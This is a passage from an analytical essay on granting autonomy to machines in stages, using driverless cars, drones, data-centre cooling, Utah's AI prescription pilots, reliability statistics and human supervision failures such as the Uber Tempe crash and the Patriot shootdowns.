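In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Each approval also specifies the roads, speeds and weather in which the cars may drive. For years the state required companies to certify that they had tested their cars adequately but set no minimum distance. Draft rules that the department published in April 2025 would set a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars.

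California began allowing Waymo's cars on freeways at up to 65 mph in early 2024, and the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In November 2026, Fortune reported that several Waymo cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

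California could withdraw permission for freeway driving alone because it had defined freeways as a separate condition. After the Cruise accident in 2023, the state had suspended all of that company's driverless permits. A partial withdrawal is proportionate if the fault is specific to the withdrawn condition. Freeway speeds make a mistake at a closure more dangerous, but city streets have closures and police cars too, and a car that misreads cones on a freeway may misread them in town. The freeway ban reduced the likely harm without establishing whether the fault was limited to freeways. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes did not establish this either, since an average over all driving can hide a weakness in one uncommon situation.

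### Drones beyond the operator's sight

The United States has widened drone operators' authority mainly through exceptions to its rules. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that rules dating from 2016 require most commercial operators to keep a drone in sight unless they obtain an individual waiver. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes the steps that followed, from a pilot programme to expanded waivers under which companies routinely fly beyond sight. Each applicant must persuade the FAA that its own operation is safe, so one company's success does not automatically widen another's authority.

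In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace most of this case-by-case approval. The proposed rule would also grant authority in stages, based on fleet size. A delivery company could fly up to 100 small drones under a permit, but for a larger fleet it would need a certificate, which would require a formal safety management system. Considering fleet size makes sense because a software fault can affect every drone that runs the same version.

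DroneXL (2026) reports that the 1 February 2026 deadline for a final rule passed without one, and that the most contested provision concerned right of way. Crewed aircraft have traditionally had priority over drones, but the FAA proposed that in some low-altitude airspace a drone would not have to yield to a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. Thousands of flights in which the drone always gave way would be poor evidence about such a rule, because its effects depend on how pilots behave when the duty to avoid a collision passes to them. The FAA sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

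### Cooling Google's data centres

A company can also grant authority in stages without a regulator. By 2016 Google was using neural networks from its subsidiary DeepMind to recommend settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in its data centres, and human operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the companies announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly.

Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence options and checks the rest against safety limits the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen settings again before applying them. This local system is a constraint layer, and it can run the cooling by conventional rules if the operators switch off AI control or the link to the AI fails.

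Google and DeepMind said they made the change because operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. They did not publish an accuracy threshold that the recommendations had to meet first. They limited the software to a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle, even though this reduced energy savings. Savings grew from about 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months, as the system accumulated data.

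Cooling suits this approach because temperatures in a large building change slowly, so operators have time to intervene. The recommendation stage also tested nearly the same decisions the software later made on its own. But it could not test how the software would respond to the results of its own rapid adjustments, because people chose which recommendations to carry out and when.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

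Utah's acne pilot specifies more of the five parts than most schemes do. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of an adult's face and answers to a questionnaire, then issues a prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes the pilot's three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

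*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from topical treatments approved in advance and that the pilot excludes severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suspends some state rules for 12 months, and only for the activities in the company's proposal. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

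*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) adds the company's account of the tests for promotion. To advance, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The initial stage lasts at least four weeks and the next at least eight, so sampling could not begin before late December 2026. The company's account differs on some details. It describes two physicians approving each early prescription, and a 10% sample taken monthly instead of weekly. A monthly check could leave a new fault undiscovered for several weeks longer.

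The stages can detect very different error rates. If physicians found no harmful errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they found none through the 500th patient, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. Suppose that, once sampling began, the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them contained a harmful error. Reviewing a 10% sample would catch such an error about once every ten months. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, so sampling could last little more than nine months and might miss every such error.

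Physicians also review every case with a reported side effect, so the later checks are better at catching errors that patients notice than silent ones, such as mistaking another skin disease for acne. Agreement with physicians also doesn't guarantee that the AI is right, because a physician who sees its recommendation first may accept a doubtful choice that they would not have made alone.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how slowly a staged scheme can move. The pilot covers 192 drugs, and physicians were to check renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot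 remained in its first phase throughout its first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, but the sample was small and the reviewers worked with Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

On 20 April 2026, before these results were available, the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the renewal pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board could only recommend this, because the agreement was with the AI policy office. Nolla Health consulted the board before its own launch.

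The table compares the schemes by the five parts of a grant.

| Scheme | Permitted actions | Conditions | Human check | Evidence to advance | Events that reduce authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine flights | Fly further from an airport | Diversion time, region, weather at airports | Pilots throughout | Shutdown rate and airline experience | Shutdowns with a common or systemic cause |
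| California's driverless cars | Test, then carry the public | Roads, speeds, weather | Safety driver, then remote staff | Company's testing and regulators' approval | Unsafe driving or misleading information |
| EASA's levels | Assist, work in a team, act alone | Set for each product | Decreases with each level | None in the scale | None in the scale |
| US drone waivers | Fly beyond sight | Terms of each waiver | Remote crew | Operator's own safety case | Breach of the waiver's terms |
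| Train grades | Drive, then handle doors and emergencies | Equipment on each line | Driver, attendant, then control room | None in the scale | None in the scale |
| Google's cooling | Recommend settings, then apply them | Operators' safety limits | Approve each change, then supervise | No published threshold | Operator's decision or a lost link |
| Utah's acne pilot | Prescribe approved skin treatments | Adults without severe acne, for one year | Approve all, review all, then sample | 95% agreement, no serious harm, state approval | A serious adverse event blocks promotion; the waiver expires |

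### Hazards that appear only at later stages

Granting authority in stages limits the damage a system can do while people know least about it. It also produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because real patients and roads differ from test cases, and it gives operators an earlier stage to return to if problems appear. Where thresholds are explicit, as they are for engine shutdown rates, manufacturers can see which improvements will qualify their systems for more authority.

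The weakness of the method is that a system can do well at an early stage because its worst hazards have not yet arisen. Human supervision can hide some of them. A safety driver takes over after a collision, so years of testing with safety drivers would reveal little about whether an empty car will move off with someone underneath it, as Cruise's did. Other hazards grow as the system is given more authority. An airliner's cargo fire suppression system must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. A system that lasts 75 minutes is enough for an aircraft limited to 60-minute diversions, but no number of flights within that limit would show that it is dangerous on a 180-minute diversion.

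The FAA identified hazards of this kind by working out what would change rather than waiting for accidents. Beyond 180 minutes, it requires satellite voice links because ordinary radio can fail on remote routes. For long flights near the poles, it also requires plans for freezing fuel and for passengers stranded in extreme cold.

A safe record can also lose its relevance when operating conditions change. Until 2007 the FAA had no comparable rules for long flights by aircraft with three or four engines. When it proposed them, many operators of these aircraft objected, pointing to 35 years of safe flying. The FAA replied that airlines were moving to more remote routes while airports along them were closing. It cited a Boeing study of a modern four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour route. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7 and 12½ hours into the flight, the aircraft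 would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it burns more fuel, and could then reach neither its origin nor its destination. The FAA still exempted cargo flights by these aircraft from most of the rule because it could not justify the cost. The FAA's later guidance, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), applies the extended-range rules to passenger aircraft with more than two engines only beyond 180 minutes.

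A regulator can reduce the problem by testing the next stage's hazards directly before granting it. With the Boeing 777, the FAA began to let manufacturers replace service experience with design analysis and demanding tests. *Appendix K* requires these manufacturers to fly maximum-length diversions, some on one engine, and to test the crew's ability to cope with the worst system failures likely in service. They must also show that they have removed the faults that caused trouble on their earlier aircraft. This method has the opposite weakness to staging, because engineers can test only for hazards they have thought of. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to keep their systems for reporting and correcting problems running during the early years of service. Under a middle route, the FAA accepts as little as 15,000 engine-hours of service if the manufacturer also does most of the analysis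 and testing.

The equivalent for software would be to deliberately test it on cases like the closed freeway lane, the collision with nobody at the wheel, or the skin disease that resembles acne, instead of waiting for one to occur. The evidence also has to come from the version that will receive the wider authority. An engine modification goes through its own approval, but a company can send new driving software to a whole fleet overnight. Miles driven by the old version are then only indirect evidence about the new one.

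Returning to an earlier stage becomes harder as people depend more on the wider authority. An airline that loses its 180-minute approval may have to abandon routes for which it has already sold tickets, and a city that has lost its taxi drivers cannot quickly replace driverless cars. Regulators can make withdrawal easier by granting authority in parts that they can remove separately, and by requiring the operator to keep the earlier arrangement working, including its trained staff.

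## How much operating evidence a wider grant needs

The limits of about 3% and 0.6% on harmful errors in Utah's acne pilot, after 100 and 500 patients without one, come from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* in every case, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make the observed record less than 5% likely, so the largest value left satisfies

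(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For small *p* the left side is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Setting *n* to 100 and then 500 gives the two Utah limits. Likewise, after *n* failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on a constant failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour. The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

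### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log those hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for a way around this limit and did not find one. One approach they considered is to fix each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program had a 98% chance of failing on an input after the first fault was fixed and a 0.08% chance after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet an aviation requirement after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

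Running several separately written versions does not solve the problem either, because engineers would have to know how often the versions fail together. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure.

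The limit is less severe for a system that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program handling one input a day could reach the same standard in about 16 months if engineers tested it at ten inputs a second. Testing at that rate would save no time for a flight controller, which already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking how long a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep going. For an observer with no prior belief about the program, the chance that it survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ failure-free hours is

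*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. An observer who tests a program for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it has even odds of running for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed that before the test.

### Deaths and injuries on the road

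The requirement for cars is less extreme but still hard to test. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* starts from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it equaled the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

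A safe car could also easily fail the 275-million-mile test. Average human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A car twice as safe would cause 1.5 on average, and would have only a 22% chance of passing by causing none.

Frequent outcomes take fewer miles to judge because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events observed. Americans report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for injuries needs only about 4 million injury-free miles. A regulator can therefore learn fairly soon whether a driverless car injures people less often than human drivers do, but it takes much longer to learn whether the car kills people less often. A lower injury rate makes a lower death rate more likely but does not establish it, since a car could avoid many minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

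### Starting from earlier evidence

Earlier evidence, such as a proof about part of the design or the record of a similar system, can reduce the amount of road testing needed. A developer's past success is weaker support than it looks. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who started with no opinion of the developer and then saw eight projects out of eight succeed should give the ninth only a 90% chance of success.

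Assessors can seldom turn such evidence into a probability for every possible failure rate, and choosing a mathematically convenient distribution can build in optimism that nobody has justified. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the mathematics finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. In one case they describe, the target is again the average human death rate, and the calculation runs as follows:

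1. Before any driving, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than the target.
2. The worst case puts the other 10% on cars that only just miss the target, because these are the hardest bad cars to expose.
3. The fleet drives 69 million miles without a death. Cars that are 100 times safer than the target would manage this about 99% of the time, and cars that just miss it about 47% of the time.
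4. The assessor's confidence that the cars meet the target becomes 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%.

The requirement drops from 275 million miles to 69 million because the assessor is already 90% confident at the start, and the driving only has to raise that to 95%. An assessor who began at 50% would need about 270 million miles, almost as many as with no prior evidence. The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independent of the others, and that the cars do not change. The initial confidence seems to me the hardest part to defend for a learned driver, because the verification methods that might support it were designed for conventional software.

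A claim about a limited amount of future driving is easier to support. Bishop and colleagues estimate the chance that a fleet will drive a given distance without an accident. They use this to work out how far it can go before the risk exceeds an agreed limit, a distance they call the confidence horizon. Suppose an assessor is initially 90% sure that a fleet's cars will never cause a certain kind of accident, and the fleet then completes its first stage without one. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the other 10%, the chance of driving the same distance again without such an accident is about 97%, and the chance of driving another ten times that distance without one is about 93%.

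This supports granting authority in stages, with each clean period justifying a longer one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to new airliners. It proposes justifying the first six months with a small fleet and using that experience to justify the next six. A growing fleet uses up the horizon quickly. If 100 cars have driven for a year and the fleet grows to 1,000, it will cover the same distance again in about five weeks. The public also bears the risk from the initial 10% doubt, since the first stage begins before any operating evidence exists.

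Failure-free driving is weaker evidence of reliability when the driving is repetitive. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if tests may be correlated, conservative confidence can rise with failure-free testing, reach a peak and then fall towards zero. Even a very good system should eventually fail if it is imperfect, so a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are all alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence does not fall in this way if the prior belief is that the system may have no faults, as with a simple reactor protection system.

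### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has the largest record for driverless cars. Fortune reported in November 2026 that they had 82% fewer injury crashes, a figure from safety data that Waymo itself publishes and updates. The data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the approximate intervals assume that the human rate is known exactly.

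| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so the main doubt is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo's human benchmark covers all passenger vehicles on ordinary roads in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where its cars drive most. It excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about the freeway driving that California stopped in November. Because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, it is suited to testing whether replacing average drivers reduces injuries, but not whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody has the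 mileage data to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers directly.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The difference would disappear only if the human rate were more than five times too high. Insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, also show a reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Waymo took part in that research. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found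 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and many of those may have been other drivers running into its cars. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the company's most serious crashes from an earlier period and judged that the crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a detached wheel, not by the driving software.

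The record supports much weaker conclusions about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. That average includes freeways and rural roads, so it may not be a fair comparison for city streets. The low combined total of serious injuries and deaths is encouraging, but it includes too few events to show how the risk of death alone compares.

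### Updates, new places and rare events

Waymo's figures pool every software release since driverless service began. An update can remove a fault or add one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm a bad fix can do has no limit.

It takes fewer miles to detect an increase in frequent problems than in rare ones. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about seven in the next 5 million miles instead of three or four. Even if the rate had not changed, the fleet would have seven or more about one time in 18, so the company would have reason for suspicion but not proof. If the update doubled only the rate of serious injuries, the fleet would probably have none in 5 million miles with either version.

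Old evidence keeps some value if there is good reason to think the new situation is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a vehicle that moves to an area with fewer difficult situations and completes 200 driving scenarios there without failure. With no earlier record, conservative confidence in its safety is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this only to about 90%, and a longer record from that area would hardly raise it further. The limit depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, including how sure they are that the new area is no harder.

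A new city can be harder than an average across cities suggests. Waymo's injury rate ranged from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the local human drivers are. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the independent study's overall result, although Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how the cars would handle a northern winter. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

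For rare situations, the *n* in the 3/*n* rule should be the number of encounters, not miles. If a car met a closed freeway lane once in 100,000 miles, a million faultless freeway miles would include about ten closures. After ten successes, a failure rate as high as 26% is still plausible. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, which would at least show an assessor which situations have little evidence.

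### Near misses, simulation and interventions

Near misses are more common than crashes, so their rate is quicker to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 96 events are enough to estimate a rate to within 20%. If near misses happened once in 10,000 miles, recording that many would take about a million miles. But it is hard to know how many near misses correspond to one crash, and an update can change the ratio. If engineers counted every hard stop as a near miss, a car that had become slower to notice pedestrians might brake hard less often and look safer.

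Simulation can repeat a rare event thousands of times with small variations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the sequence, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This provides evidence about deaths that the road record cannot yet provide. But human drivers had caused all these crashes, so they could not include a new kind of accident like Cruise's, in which a car moved off with someone underneath. Simulated miles count towards the 3/*n* bound only if the mix of situations matches real driving and the simulator reproduces the faults that matter. Jäger and colleagues' robot passed 4,000 simulated runs but then strayed more than five metres from its path in the real world.

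Interventions by a constraint layer show directly how often the primary controller needs correcting. They are a poorer measure of how often the layer itself fails, because a hazard that the monitor misses triggers no intervention. A fall in interventions could mean that the controller has improved, or that it has started to make mistakes the monitor cannot detect. Operators therefore need a separate record, such as stored sensor data that someone checks afterwards.

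Even with a complete record, the layer does not remove the basic limit on what operating evidence can show. Suppose the controller issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the layer has caught all 300 such commands so far. The chance that it misses one could still be about 1%, which would allow one missed command in 100,000 hours. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the layer would have to catch three million unsafe commands in a row. At one per 1,000 hours, that would take three billion hours, the same time needed to test the whole system without regard to its parts. Bishop and colleagues likewise argue that a car monitor's effectiveness depends on the vehicle it guards, so adding one does not reduce the testing needed to demonstrate safety statistically.

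Engineers can gather cases faster by deliberately provoking unsafe commands, but only for hazards they have thought of. The remaining confidence has to come from analysis of the layer itself or from a design that relies less on any one component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that did not allow assessors to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system.

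## Human supervision of partly autonomous vehicles and weapons

In many vehicles and weapons, the separate protection is a person. How much that person adds depends largely on when they act.

An approver decides on each action before the machine takes it, as Utah's physicians do for the first 100 acne patients. A supervisor watches the machine act and can interrupt it, as a safety driver does. Engineers call the approver "in the loop" and the supervisor "on the loop". A task-setter chooses the goal, place and time limit, then leaves the machine to work, as a commander does when sending a drone to search a stretch of sea for enemy warships.

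An approver can run out of time. If 20 drones each propose a target every ten minutes, one operator has 30 seconds for each proposal, and sees only the information that the drones send. A task-setter can take hours over a decision, but the information behind it goes out of date. The stretch of sea may hold only warships at noon and a ferry by six o'clock. A supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm is done:

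*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>.

Auto GCAS avoids this difficulty by reversing the roles, since the pilot flies and the software interrupts.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the human operator's problems worse. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails.

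Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs better control than usual. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

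Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If a computer decides faster than a person can, using more data, the person cannot check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge drew her argument mostly from process plants, but later measurements support much of it. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

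Her remedies depend on how fast the process fails and how easily it can be stopped. If shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Where people do have to take over, they need regular practice, on a simulator if necessary. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

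### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving simulators. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, although averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

Many of those experiments staged an emergency, which hurries people. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton instead let 26 drivers take over when they felt ready. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 190 metres in six seconds and 800 metres in 26.

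A designer who allowed only the median takeover time would leave half of drivers without enough time. The figures also measure when drivers took the controls, which may be some time before they fully understood the traffic around them. These drivers were signalled to take over, whereas a safety driver often has to notice the need unaided.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

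| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
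| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the system discarded her movement history each time it changed her classification. Without that history it had no measured direction for her, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move as objects in the new class usually do. For a vehicle or bicycle, that meant following the lane, but she was walking across the lanes. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

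Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her that the delay had begun. When a collision still looked unavoidable after that second, the design called for a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

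The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and direction. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed for which Volvo rated the pedestrian function. Volvo's system would have reacted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's recognised the emergency, so the large difference in outcome came mostly from what each system did next.

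The operator looked down towards the centre console six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she had looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

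The operator had driven this route 73 times with the system in control, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then introduced a simpler tablet and combined the jobs, which let it run more cars. The company prohibited phone use but rarely checked the cabin videos unless someone reported a possible violation. In less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking the rule. It had never disciplined her, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash.

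The protections looked separate but each depended on another:

- Uber could do without Volvo's emergency braking only if its own system or the operator would brake instead.
- Uber's system held back its braking on the assumption that the operator was watching.
- The operator could keep watching for hours only if the job held her attention, and the system's usual competence made that harder.
- Uber relied on other employees to report a distracted operator, although it had removed the colleague best placed to see one.

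The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. Both findings seem right, but Uber's part deserves more attention from designers, because Bainbridge had described this kind of operator lapse 35 years earlier.

Uber and Volvo had considered the two braking systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving. It also changed its own software to keep an object's movement history after reclassification, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision.

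### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed, height and flight path, and can recommend a launch to its crew or fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and received no answer. Believing that a missile was coming at them, they fired under engagement rules that allowed self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

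A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide. It found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had little access to information about wider air traffic. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

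Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that batteries received too little information from other sensors, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every sortie had passed a battery and the computer had mistaken one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its warnings would have concerned friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust the computer would have had good reason to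 doubt each warning, even though the computer classified aircraft correctly 99.99% of the time.

Operators formally supervised the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, but their screen showed them the classification they were supposed to check. The one independent test had failed, and a minute was too short to find another. Their approval therefore added little protection against a mistake by the computer. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by changes to the software, displays and training.

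### Testing and review under Directive 3000.09

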